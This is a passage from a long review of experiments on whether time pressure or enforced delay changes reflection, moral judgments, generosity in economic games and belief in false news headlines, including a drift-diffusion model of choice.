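The training may have taught people to spot trick questions, which is not quite the same as making them more reflective. Justification and payment had small effects, and when Isler and Yilmaz compared them with each of the two control groups separately, each effect was significant against only one. The evidence is stronger for justification than for payment because justification had also worked in the 2020 experiment.

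This experiment could have missed an equally small effect of waiting. With about 200 people in each delay group and 407 in the combined control group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The results are good evidence that a short wait does much less than training, but weaker evidence that it does less than justification or payment.

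Training and payment are hard to use with moral questions. An experimenter can't pay people for the right answer to the footbridge dilemma or correct their mistakes on it. The experimenter can ask for a justification, but people who must explain themselves may choose whichever answer is easier to defend to a researcher.

### What deadlines did on the same test

Time pressure did lower reflection scores. Isler and Yilmaz told some participants to answer each question within 10 seconds and others within 5. Although only 63% of answers met the 10-second limit and 30% met the 5-second limit, both groups gave fewer correct answers than the control group. They also gave more of the tempting wrong answers, with increases of 0.28 standard deviations under the 10-second limit and 0.35 under the 5-second limit. Other mistakes increased too, so time pressure added noise as well as making people more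 intuitive.

Participants who had to wait 10 seconds scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than participants with a 10-second limit. The gap between a 20-second wait and a 5-second limit was 0.48. Most of the difference probably came from the deadlines, since waiting barely changed scores compared with control groups that had no time rule. Without those groups, Isler and Yilmaz might have taken the gaps as proof that waiting makes people think.

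The same caution applies to the two-response method. Isler and Yilmaz had some participants answer within 5 seconds, then look at their answer again and confirm or change it after at least 10 more seconds. The final answers were 0.51 standard deviations better than the hasty ones, but no better than those of a control group that answered once at its own pace. Bago and colleagues found the same for choices about money. Two-response studies therefore seem to compare hasty thinking with ordinary thinking.

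Even requiring a written justification did not make the final answers better than the control group's. Participants who had to write one spent a median of 41 seconds on their second answer, compared with 14 seconds for those who did not, but the two groups scored about the same. Those who wrote could see their first answer as they did so, and some may have used the justification to defend it.

### A wait of one minute

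Bilancini and colleagues used a longer delay and got a more encouraging result. They gave 598 people six questions, including the three original ones. Some people had 30 seconds to answer each question, some had to wait a minute before answering, and the rest could answer whenever they liked. The percentages below follow from their published statistical models.

| Time rule | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
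|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second limit | 36% | 44% | 20% |
| Self-paced | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 60-second wait | 49% | 39% | 12% |

Bilancini and colleagues conclude that delay promotes deliberation. When they compared individual answers, the difference between the delayed and self-paced groups was significant (p = 0.003). But that test treats the 3,588 answers as if each came from a different person. In fact each person gave six, and someone who is good at these puzzles will tend to get several right, so the answers contain less information than they would if they came from 3,588 people. When they compared the number of correct answers per person, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060).

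A gain of 6 percentage points is about a third of a question on a six-question test, or roughly 0.19 standard deviations. Isler and Yilmaz could easily have missed an effect of that size, so the studies do not contradict each other. A minute is also three to six times as long as the waits they tested, and may be long enough for some people to get bored with watching the clock and check their answer.

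Bilancini and colleagues also report that the wait helped men but not women. They looked for this only after their planned analysis, and the difference between the effects on men and women was not significant.

Time pressure had a different effect here than in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment. The share of correct answers fell by 6 percentage points, but nearly all the additional errors were something other than the tempting wrong answers. Bilancini and colleagues suggest that hurried participants were confused or read carelessly, since they had to both read and answer within the 30 seconds. If haste has the same effect in a dilemma or an economic game, a change in answers under time pressure may reflect confusion or careless reading rather than intuition.

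### Waits with something to think about

People can check their answer to the bat-and-ball question by adding two prices. In a moral dilemma it is less obvious how to use extra time, so some experimenters have given participants an argument to consider.

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) had participants read about consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, in a story written to leave few practical reasons for condemning it. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. Some participants judged the behaviour immediately, and others had extra time to deliberate.

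This design tests whether people think while they wait. If they do, they should recognize that the weak argument is weak, and the strong argument should become more persuasive by comparison. Otherwise, waiting should not change how the two arguments compare. Paxton and colleagues found that the strength of the argument mattered only when participants had extra time, which is the pattern expected if people think while they wait.

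However, the experiment had only 142 participants. By the formula used above for sex differences in giving, a sample that small has an 80% chance of detecting a change in the argument's effect only if the change is at least about 0.94 standard deviations. The published effect corresponds to a smaller change, about 0.8 standard deviations.

In *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, Herec, Sýkora and colleagues repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 347 students in Brno. The students read a translation of the story on their phones after a lecture. They rated the siblings' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), either right after reading the argument or two minutes later.

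| | Weak argument | Strong argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Two-minute wait | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The wait made no difference to how much the argument's strength mattered (p = 0.973). The data are compatible with a change of up to about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction, about half the size of the original effect. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) also reports a second replication, with 717 students, in which the strong argument was very slightly more persuasive. Again, this did not depend on whether students had two minutes to think.

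Herec and colleagues suggest that the Czech students may have had firmer views. The students' ratings were much lower than those in the original study, and 65% of students in the first replication chose one of the two lowest points on the scale. People who feel that strongly may not change their judgment, however long they think. Herec and colleagues also consider whether students kept their first reaction and did not use the two minutes to reflect. They recommend that future studies ask people to give reasons for their judgment.

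Paxton and colleagues' other experiment used puzzles instead of a wait. Participants who took the Cognitive Reflection Test before judging moral dilemmas gave more consequentialist answers, apparently because the trick questions had made them more reflective. This result has not held up well either. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, records two failed attempts to repeat the 2012 study. In the one it describes, people who saw the puzzles first did not give more consequentialist answers.

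Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) studied people who should be especially good at using time to reflect. They gave moral puzzles to professional philosophers and other academics and measured two kinds of inconsistency. In an order effect, people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently depending on which they read first. In a framing effect, people change their answer when the same facts are worded differently. In the best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 over a gamble on saving all 600, but not when the same programme is described as one in which 400 will certainly die.

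The order and wording of cases are not good reasons to change one's mind, so their effects on people's judgments should shrink if people reflect well. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it, but the order and framing effects did not shrink. Philosophers were as susceptible to these effects as other academics, and so were participants who said they already knew the trolley problem or had a stable opinion about it.

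The delay could have failed because participants didn't use it to think, even with these instructions. That explanation is harder to apply to the experts, because many of them must have spent hours on these cases before the experiment. Those hours were not randomly assigned, and philosophers may also differ from other academics in other ways. Still, if reflection removed framing effects, people who had thought about the same puzzles for years should have shown at least somewhat smaller ones.

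Some earlier studies suggest that writing down reasons works better. Miller and Fagley (1991) and several later teams found that people who had to justify their choice in the disease problem were less affected by its wording. Other researchers have found that justification makes no difference or makes decisions worse. These findings don't show that philosophers would have done better if they had written down their reasons, but they are a reason not to treat a pause with instructions as the strongest test of reflection.

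### Telling an idle wait from thought that changes nothing

When an enforced delay has no effect on a moral judgment, people may not have used the time to think, or they may have thought about the question and reached the same answer. Most null results on delay don't show which happened. The cooperation experiments, for instance, mostly compared time pressure with a 10-second wait. If a wait that short doesn't change how people think, those experiments tested the effect of haste on cooperation but barely tested the effect of reflection.

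To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs a task that gets people to think about the judgment itself. Suppose half of self-paced participants accept a sacrifice, and so do half of those who wait 20 seconds. A third group has to write down the best reason for each side before answering. If people didn't think during the wait, but thinking does affect the judgment, acceptance in the third group should move away from 50%, or many people should change their answers in opposite directions. If thinking doesn't affect the judgment, their answers should stay the same even though they have clearly considered both sides.

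An experimenter could check whether participants reflected on a dilemma by testing whether they respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, as Paxton and colleagues did. A higher score on the Cognitive Reflection Test would not be enough, because someone may work hard on the test's puzzles and then answer the dilemma on instinct. If the task made people better at telling good arguments from bad but did not change their average judgment, the experimenter could reasonably conclude that they had thought about the dilemma and that thinking had not shifted the average.

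Studies also need to test the delay separately from what people are asked to do during it. In one experiment in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, with 508 participants, one group had a delay before deciding whether to punish another player and was encouraged to deliberate during it. The other group had neither. This comparison shows the combined effect of the delay and the encouragement, but not whether the delay contributed anything. Four groups (delay only, encouragement only, both and neither) would show that, but they would have to be large. Ruling out a difference as small as 0.1 standard deviations takes more than 3,000 people for a single comparison between two groups.

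Nobody seems to have run the full experiment, but some evidence suggests that thinking can change moral judgments. In the study that Kara-Yakoubian reports, thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral norms, although the writing task may also have led them to give more respectable answers. If that result is right, a plausible explanation for at least some of the null results on dilemmas is that people didn't think while they waited.

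## What does a deadline change inside a decision?

A deadline may make people choose on less evidence without switching them to a different kind of thinking. The drift-diffusion model describes this mathematically. If people start out leaning toward generosity or selfishness, the model explains how time pressure could make generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish while the average stays the same. One experiment with dictator games found this pattern. A later one found only a weak sign of it, and time pressure made even generous people slightly more selfish.

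### Choosing as gathering evidence

Suppose someone is deciding whether to share money or keep it. In the model, at each moment she gets a noisy impression of which option is better, and these impressions add up to a running total, x. The total rises when an impression favours sharing and falls when it favours keeping. She shares if x reaches an upper boundary, a, and keeps the money if it reaches a lower boundary, −a.

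The drift, v, is the average rate at which the total changes. It is positive if she prefers sharing on the whole, and larger the more strongly she prefers it. Noise moves the total at random around this trend. To keep the formulas simple, the noise has a variance of one per second. The starting point, z, is the total before she has considered anything, so it is zero for someone with no prior leaning and negative for someone who leans towards keeping.

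The chance P that she shares follows from a property of this process: the average value of exp(−2vx) does not change over time. It begins at exp(−2vz) and must end at either exp(−2va) or exp(2va), so

exp(−2vz) = P × exp(−2va) + (1 − P) × exp(2va).

Solving for P gives

P = (1 − exp(−2v(z + a))) ÷ (1 − exp(−4va)),

which matches the error rate that Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give in different letters. With no prior leaning, it reduces to

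P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2va)).

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that this is the logit formula economists have long used for choices. It also has the same form as the reward-model formula given earlier, with 2va in place of the difference in scores.

Researchers represent time pressure by moving the boundaries closer together, so that people decide on less evidence. Suppose v = 0.5 and z = 0. Moving the boundaries from ±2 to ±0.5 cuts her average decision time from 3 seconds to about a quarter of a second, and she shares 62% of the time instead of 88%. Her preference is the same in both cases, but with the closer boundaries she more often stops when noise has temporarily put the wrong option ahead.

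A prior leaning affects her choice much more when she is rushed. If she starts at z = −0.25, a little closer to keeping, she still shares 84% of the time when the boundaries are at ±2, but only 35% of the time when they are at ±0.5. Her starting point is an eighth of the way to the keeping boundary in the first case and half of the way in the second.

| Drift v | Starting point z | Shares, unhurried (a = 2) | Shares, hurried (a = 0.5) |
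|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 88% | 62% |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 84% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 91% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 66% | 77% |

In the model, hurried and unhurried people weigh the same evidence in the same way, yet sharing rises from 35% to 84% with more time. An experimenter who saw this rise might wrongly conclude that people are intuitively selfish and become generous when they reflect.

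In the last row, haste strengthens a preference, which requires a prior leaning. But a leaning isn't always enough for this to happen. In the third row, the leaning is the same but the drift is stronger, and haste moves the answers towards 50%.

Someone who believes in two types of thinking could call the starting point an intuition, so the two theories are more similar than they seem. They differ on what happens next. If a deadline makes people fall back on an automatic answer, the attractiveness of the particular options should matter little. If people still weigh evidence under a deadline, they should answer faster when one option is much better for them than the other.

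Chen and Krajbich (2018), in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, tested this with a 2-second limit. Even then, people answered faster when the options differed more in value to them. This favours the drift-diffusion model over a simple automatic reply, although an intuitive process sensitive to the amounts of money could produce the same result.

### Why a quick answer need not be intuitive

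With no prior leaning, the average decision time in the model is

(a ÷ v) × (2P − 1),

plus whatever time people need to read the question and press a key. With the boundaries at ±2, this gives 3.9 seconds for a weak preference (v = 0.1), 3.0 seconds for a moderate one (v = 0.5) and 1.0 second for a strong one (v = 2). Strong preferences lead to fast choices because the total heads almost straight for one boundary.

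This is a problem for anyone who treats the faster of two choices as the intuitive one. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an experiment on whether people intuitively prefer ale or bourbon. If the experimenter happens to offer excellent ales and cheap bourbons, most people will strongly prefer the ale and choose it quickly. If the ales are poor and the bourbons are fine, people will choose bourbon quickly.

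The same thing happened in Krajbich and colleagues' dictator game, where 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish split and a more generous one. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, a significant difference. But participants chose the selfish split 64% of the time, so they faced more easy selfish choices than easy generous ones. After the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one split to the other, the two kinds of choice took equally long.

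They also showed that an experimenter can reverse the relation between speed and generosity. In a public goods game, 175 students in Zurich decided how much to contribute at three rates of return. At the middle rate, every player received half a unit for each unit contributed, as in Rand, Greene and Nowak's experiments.

| Return to each player per unit given | Average given | Given by the faster half | Given by the slower half |
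|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half of deciders gave less than the slower half when giving was expensive and more when it was cheap. The difference at the middle rate was not significant (p = 0.12). If fast decisions revealed a general intuition to cooperate, the faster half should have given more at every rate.

The same pattern appears in choices about waiting for money. People choosing between $25 now and a larger sum later took about equally long to choose either option. When Krajbich and colleagues dropped the trials in which waiting was most attractive, choices of the immediate money became significantly faster (1.15 seconds against 1.26). A researcher who had started with the smaller set of trials could have reported that impatience is intuitive.

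Rand has accepted this criticism of response times. Across seven studies in Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, people took longest over intermediate contributions and were quick to give either a lot or very little. Making people feel more torn slowed them down and led to more intermediate choices. Encouraging them to use intuition raised cooperation but did not make them feel less torn. In a meta-analysis of 5,232 people by Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues, *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, strongly prosocial people were quick to cooperate and strongly individualistic people were quick to defect.

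None of this discredits experiments that randomly assign people to a deadline, because the researcher sets the pace in those experiments, not the difficulty of the choice. Krajbich and colleagues say that their results do not directly address such experiments. In *Cooperation and decision time*, Evans and Rand (2018) also distinguish between speed that people choose and speed that a researcher imposes, but they still regarded deadlines as a way to reveal intuition. The drift-diffusion model also challenges that view, because under the model a deadline could change people's choices without changing how they think.

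### Prior leanings under pressure

Chen and Krajbich tested this explanation on 102 people, mostly at the University of Konstanz. Each person made 200 choices between a selfish split and a more generous one. In one block of 50 choices they had to answer within 2 seconds, and in another they had to look at the options for 10 seconds before answering. The other two blocks had no time restrictions.

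In one choice, the selfish split gave 95 points to the person choosing and 18 to the other player, and the generous one gave 85 and 21. Chen and Krajbich assumed that people value a split at

own payoff − β × (own payoff − other's payoff),

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of being ahead. The selfish split is then worth 95 − 77β and the generous one 85 − 64β, so only someone with a β above 10 ÷ 13, or about 0.77, would choose the generous split. By varying the amounts, they could estimate each person's β separately for each time rule.

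People who were generous at their own pace became more generous under time pressure (p = 0.024), and people who were selfish at their own pace became more selfish (p = 0.041). Enforced delay made the selfish people less selfish (p = 0.004). It may also have made the generous people less generous, but that change was not significant (p = 0.167).

Narrower boundaries alone can't explain these results, because without a prior leaning they push everyone towards 50%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because people chosen for extreme scores usually score closer to the average the next time, but here they moved further away from it.

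Chen and Krajbich then looked for the leanings. Changing the starting point or the drift can produce the same share of generous choices, but the two changes affect response times differently. In the example with v = 0.5, z = −0.25 and boundaries at ±2, keeping takes 2.7 seconds on average and sharing takes 3.3, because the total starts closer to keeping. With z = 0, both would take 3.0 seconds. Someone who keeps money unusually fast, given how attractive the options are, probably leaned toward keeping it beforehand.

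The starting-point estimates used only the blocks with no time rule. On a scale from 0 (at the generous boundary) to 1 (at the selfish boundary), people who were more selfish under pressure than after a delay had an average starting point of 0.56, while those who were more generous under pressure averaged 0.45. The closer someone's starting point was to the generous boundary, the more their generosity under pressure tended to exceed their generosity after a delay (rank correlation of 0.46).

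This is the best evidence that leanings matter, because Chen and Krajbich measured people's leanings in one set of choices and used them to explain a different set. The evidence is weaker for enforced delay. People probably decided well before the 10 seconds were up, but nobody could see when, so Chen and Krajbich couldn't fit the model to those choices. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that the model applies to delayed choices.

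The experiment also doesn't show where a leaning comes from. A starting point is supposed to exist before people consider the options, but the generous option was different each time. Chen and Krajbich suggest that people first scan their own payoffs to see which option is better for them. If so, the model's starting point partly reflects what people read first.

### What people look at first

Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020) base their explanation on this idea in *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*. Someone with a second and a half to choose may have time to take in only one number properly. A selfish person will look at her own payoff, while a person who cares more about others may look at the other person's. Each then chooses mostly based on that number.

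Researchers tracked people's eyes as they took either up to 1.5 or up to 10 seconds to accept or reject proposed splits, such as $70 for themselves and $20 for a partner. Rejecting a proposal gave each player $50. Under the 1.5-second limit, people tended to look at their own amount during roughly the first 0.3 seconds. Under the 10-second limit, they showed no significant preference. People who put more weight on the partner's payoff were less inclined to look at their own amount first, especially under the short limit.

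The short time limit reduced generous choices from 41% to 37% among the 60 people in this experiment, but the drop did not recur in either of two replications. Time pressure had no reliable average effect, as in other experiments on giving.

Teoh and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the amount people see first affects their choice, since people might simply look first at whatever they already intend to act on. In it, 200 people clicked to reveal each amount, and on some trials the researchers dictated which amount came first. Under the short time limit, people made fewer generous choices when they had to see their own amount first than when they had to see their partner's. The log-odds of a generous choice fell by 0.83, which would lower a 40% rate of generous choices to about 22%. With more time, the difference was 0.17 and not significant.

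This experiment gives convincing evidence of cause and effect because the researchers chose what people saw first. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond tasks that hide information or show it for a second or two. In most cooperation experiments, for example, participants read the rules before the clock starts.

Attention may also matter when people choose between money now and money later. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review, describes an experiment by Lindner and Rose in which time pressure made people less biased towards immediate rewards. If haste released impulsive thinking, time pressure should have strengthened that bias. In the experiment, hurried participants paid more attention to the size of the payments and less to their timing, which would make a larger, later payment more attractive.

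Teoh and colleagues also compared their account with Chen and Krajbich's by fitting a model with starting points and a model that included each person's eye movements, then testing how well each predicted changes in generosity under time pressure. The starting-point model's predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.22, which was not significant, and the eye-movement model's correlated at 0.48. Their simulations suggest that when a model leaves out eye movements, the effect of an early look can show up as a prior leaning.

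The comparison somewhat favours the eye-movement model, because that model had extra information about what people were doing as they chose. With only 50 people, the comparison also doesn't rule out that prior leanings play a part. The full model, which included both eye movements and prior leanings, predicted choices under time pressure slightly better than it did without the leanings.

The two experiments also gave conflicting results on whether time pressure exaggerates people's usual behaviour. In the 2020 experiment, people's generosity under the longer limit did not predict how they changed under the shorter one (r = −0.10). Chen and Krajbich's test was stronger in one respect, because they could compare people's usual generosity with the difference between two other blocks. The 2020 experiment used the same answers to measure both usual generosity and part of the change. Someone who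 happened to choose more generously than usual under the longer limit would therefore seem to become less generous under time pressure, which can hide an exaggeration.

### The larger test in two games

In *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, Teoh, Cho and Hutcherson (2025) tested this again with 200 people and a preregistered plan. They first measured each person's social value orientation, a score for how much someone cares about other people's payoffs compared with their own. Half then played a dictator game, and the other half played a version of the ultimatum game in which the partner could veto their choice and leave both with nothing. The amounts stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them. Everyone played some blocks with a 1.5-second limit and others with a 10-second limit.

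Under the short limit, dictators looked up only one of the two amounts in about 60% of trials, compared with 6% under the long limit. In the ultimatum game, the figures were 33% and 3%. People therefore made many hurried choices after seeing only half of the information.

Time pressure did strengthen the link between people's orientation and their choices, but only slightly.

| Effect on the log-odds | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
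|---|---|---|
| Orientation on generous choices, 10-second limit | 0.713 | 0.336 |
| Orientation on generous choices, 1.5-second limit | 0.782 | 0.436 |
| Increase under time pressure | 0.069 (r = 0.019) | 0.099 (r = 0.027) |
| Increase under time pressure in orientation's effect on looking up the partner's amount first | 0.591 (r = 0.161) | 0.722 (r = 0.195) |
| Time pressure on generous choices, person of average orientation | −0.326 | −0.218 |

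In the dictator game, people whose orientation was one standard deviation more prosocial had 2.04 times the odds of making a generous choice under the long limit and 2.19 times the odds under the short one. The increase was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.033), and its 95% confidence interval included zero (−0.004 to 0.143). The evidence was stronger in the ultimatum game (0.038 to 0.161), but that effect was also very small.

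Time pressure had a larger effect on average behaviour. A dictator of average orientation who made generous choices 40% of the time under the long time limit would make them about 32% of the time under the short one. Both prosocial and selfish people became more selfish, but prosocial people changed less, so the gap between them widened. In the ultimatum game, the estimates imply that pressure would make only people with an orientation score above about 56 more generous, and the highest score in the sample was 46.

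In Teoh and colleagues' study, even prosocial people became more selfish under time pressure. The researchers considered whether this was because nobody in the sample cared more about others than about themselves, since their theory predicts that such people are the most likely to become more generous in haste. They think this is unlikely, because few people are that altruistic, yet meta-analyses have found that haste makes people more prosocial in some settings. They suspect instead that the threat of a veto was too weak to stop hurried people from putting their own payoff first. Chen and Krajbich's results also suggest that people don't have to be that altruistic to become more generous in haste. Their participants who were generous at their own pace became more generous under pressure, and they can't all have cared more about others than about themselves.

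Time pressure affected what people looked up first much more than it affected their choices. In the dictator game, prosocial people looked up their partner's amount first more often than selfish people did, and time pressure widened this difference considerably. In both games, the first amount that people saw usually predicted their choice better under the short limit. After Teoh and colleagues accounted for what people looked up first, the effect of pressure on choices no longer depended noticeably on whether people were prosocial or selfish. That fits their theory, but the dependence was so small to begin with that there was little to explain. People in this experiment also chose for themselves where to look.

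An earlier study, *The Games We Play*, found that time pressure made people look up their own amount first in the dictator game and the other person's first in the ultimatum game, where an unhappy partner can cost them money. The 2025 study did not confirm the prediction that this pattern would recur. Time pressure pushed people towards their own amount in both games, though less in the ultimatum game.

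The researchers excluded 239 of the 439 people they recruited, using rules set in advance. Everyone who remained had played under both time limits, so the exclusions can't create a difference between the limits as they did in the cooperation experiments. But 51 of the excluded people had chosen without looking up either amount in more than half of the trials under at least one limit. Guessing is one way to cope with a deadline, so the results may not describe how people in general respond to one.

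### Opposite shifts behind a null average

If haste exaggerates people's leanings, it could change many choices without changing the average. A person from the last row of the first table shares 66% of the time when unhurried and 77% when hurried. A person with the opposite leanings (v = −0.1 and z = −0.25) shares 34% of the time when unhurried and 23% when hurried. Their average is 50% in both cases.

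These shifts could explain the near-zero averages for cooperation and sacrificial dilemmas only if the two kinds of people were evenly balanced, so that the shifts cancelled out. With 70% of the first kind and 30% of the second, sharing would rise from 56% to 61%. Students in the 21-laboratory replication gave about 60% of their money, so if most of them leaned towards giving, time pressure should have raised contributions slightly. More trusting students should also have responded differently from less trusting ones, but they did not.

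Prior leanings don't easily explain the dilemma results either. Tinghög and colleagues found that hurried people more often accepted both pushing the man and turning the switch. Haste could have produced both results by giving more weight to a slight leaning towards saying yes, but that should also have raised acceptance in the lifeboat dilemma, where acceptance fell.

Chen and Krajbich found that 56 people were more selfish under time pressure than after a delay and 46 were more generous. That split alone doesn't show that real shifts in opposite directions cancelled out, because chance would also put about half of the people on each side.

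Suppose someone makes 50 choices under each time rule and has a 50% chance of being generous every time. The difference between her two percentages will have a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.10,

or 10 percentage points. About a third of such people would appear to shift by more than 10 points although the time rule had no effect on them.

Researchers can find out whether the shifts are real by measuring them twice. They could divide each person's choices into two halves, with 25 choices under each time rule in each half, and calculate the shift separately in each. If all the shifts are noise, the two sets of shifts should be uncorrelated. If people's true shifts have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation should be about

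0.10² ÷ (0.10² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 25) = 0.33.

An experiment in which each person makes a single choice can't provide this evidence. Researchers can at most measure a relevant trait beforehand, such as social value orientation, and test whether it predicts which way people respond to the deadline. They should specify the trait in advance, because with enough traits to choose from, one will seem to predict the response by chance. They also need to check that the two groups distinguished by the trait move in opposite directions. In the 2025 study, orientation predicted how much people changed, but nearly all the changes went the same way, so they couldn't have cancelled out to an average near zero.

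### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, the drift stays the same for as long as someone thinks. Extra time helps people average out the noise and overcome a prior leaning, but never gives them a new reason. If they have no prior leaning, the majority choice is the same whether they decide quickly or slowly.

Deliberation can do more than gather further evidence of the same kind. The social heuristics hypothesis, for instance, depends on players realising that nobody can return the favour. In the model, that realisation would change the direction of the drift partway through the decision. Someone considering the footbridge dilemma might also stop asking how many lives would be saved and start asking what they owe the man on the bridge. More evidence about the first question wouldn't help them answer the second.

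In 2020, Teoh and colleagues let the drift change by tying it to what people were looking at. They estimated that the short time limit lowered the boundaries a great deal, as expected, but also increased the weight people put on their own payoff and on equality. A deadline may therefore affect what people value as well as how much evidence they collect. However, a model with a changing drift can fit more patterns, so it is harder to refute unless researchers measure the cause of the change separately, as Teoh and colleagues did with eye movements.

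Nearly all of this evidence comes from people making dozens of similar choices about money, most of them in a few seconds. The model suits that task. It is less clear how it would apply to someone who reads a dilemma once and has three minutes to judge it, or who waits overnight before responding to an unfair offer. If her anger fades by morning, she sees the options differently, and no boundary setting the day before would have produced the same answer for the same reason.

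## Are slower judgments more accurate or more stable?

Time limits of six or seven seconds make people slightly worse at telling true news headlines from false ones. The experiments compared rushed judgments with judgments made at an ordinary pace, so they don't show whether making people wait would improve their accuracy. It is also unknown whether waiting makes moral judgments more stable. When researchers ask people the same moral question several times, slow answers tend to be less stable, but this is probably because people take longer when they find a choice hard.

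Researchers can measure accuracy and stability without deciding which moral view is right. A judgment is accurate if it matches a known fact, such as whether a reported event took place, and stable if the person gives the same answer when asked again. Stability doesn't make a judgment good, since a prejudice can be stable, but someone who gives opposite answers to the same question can't be right both times.

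### Headlines judged in haste

Some researchers think people use deliberation to defend their own political side, so more thought makes them readier to believe headlines that suit their party and to reject the rest. Others think deliberation mainly corrects mistakes, so it lowers belief in false headlines whichever party the headlines favour.

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested both predictions on 1,012 people recruited online. About 600 of them judged 16 headlines from social media by the two-response method. They first had seven seconds to say whether a headline accurately described something that had happened, while remembering a pattern of five dots, and then answered again with time to think. The other 400 or so answered once, at their own pace. Half the headlines were true, and both the true and the false ones were split evenly between headlines favouring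 Democrats and headlines favouring Republicans.

With time to think, people believed false headlines less often and true headlines about as often as before. The published estimates imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third, which would lower a 30% acceptance rate to about 23%. People were more likely to believe headlines that suited their party, but this bias was practically the same in their hasty and final answers.

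Hurried people were more likely than self-paced people to reject true headlines that favoured the other party. Their final answers on headlines favouring the other party were also less accurate than the self-paced group's. Bago and colleagues found the same in an earlier experiment with 623 people and politically neutral headlines. Some people seem to have stuck to their hasty answer. The improvement between the two answers was therefore a recovery from the effects of haste, and that recovery was sometimes incomplete.

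Bago and colleagues combined a deadline with a memory task, so either could have caused the mistakes. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that used only a deadline. In it, 760 Americans judged 32 headlines, either at their own pace or within six seconds. Participants earned £0.05 for each correct answer but nothing for a late one, and those with a deadline met it 98% of the time. Self-paced participants got 72.7% right and hurried ones 69.6%, a difference of about one headline in 32.

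The effect was small, but the time pressure was also mild. In a pilot study with no deadline, the median answer took 6.9 seconds.

The share of correct answers can hide what went wrong. Someone who starts calling more headlines true will get more true ones right and more false ones wrong, without being any worse at telling them apart. Sultan and colleagues separated these possibilities with signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to discriminate as

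z(share of true headlines accepted) − z(share of false headlines accepted),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Response bias is a general readiness to say "true", which raises or lowers both shares together.

Time pressure reduced discrimination between true and false headlines from 1.44 to 1.17 and did not significantly change response bias. These estimates imply that, for an average participant and unfamiliar headlines, acceptance fell from about 63% to 60% for true headlines and rose from about 13% to 18% for false ones. As in the 2020 study, people favoured headlines that suited their party, and time pressure did not change how strongly they did so.

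In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent 110 people three news items a day on their smartphones for two weeks, shortly after the items were published. An AI model had rewritten some of the items to include false information. About half the time, at random, the item disappeared after seven seconds, but participants could always take as long as they liked to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5.

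Participants rated true news 1.09 points higher than false news when they had no time limit on reading. The limit shrank this gap by 0.27 points, mostly because participants believed false news more.

| Experiment | Time limit | Compared with | False news, in haste | True news, in haste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bago and colleagues | 7 seconds, with a memory task | The same people's final answers | Believed more | No clear change |
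| Sultan and colleagues | 6 seconds to read and answer | A self-paced group | Believed more | Believed less |
| Shevchenko and colleagues | 7 seconds to read | The same people with no reading limit | Believed more | No significant change |

The smartphone study makes it harder to say why haste causes mistakes. Participants had unlimited time to deliberate, yet still believed more false news when they had less time to read. They may have missed the detail that showed a story was false. The other two deadlines also covered reading, and Bago and colleagues set theirs at the average time people took to read a headline. Some of the harm from haste could therefore come from people not taking in the question, which a pause after reading would not fix.

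Time to think should help only when what people know points to the right answer. In the earlier drift-diffusion example, more time raised the chance of choosing the option the evidence favoured from 62% to 88%. If a hoax made the evidence favour the wrong answer just as strongly, more time would lower accuracy from 38% to 12%. Similarly, Bago, Rand and Pennycook note in *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?* that analytic thinking tends to make people's conclusions fit their prior beliefs better, which may not make the conclusions more accurate.

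### How often people change their answers

Footbridge dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so researchers test how reliable moral judgments are by asking the same people again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). The researchers changed the characters' names the second time so that participants would be less likely to remember the stories.

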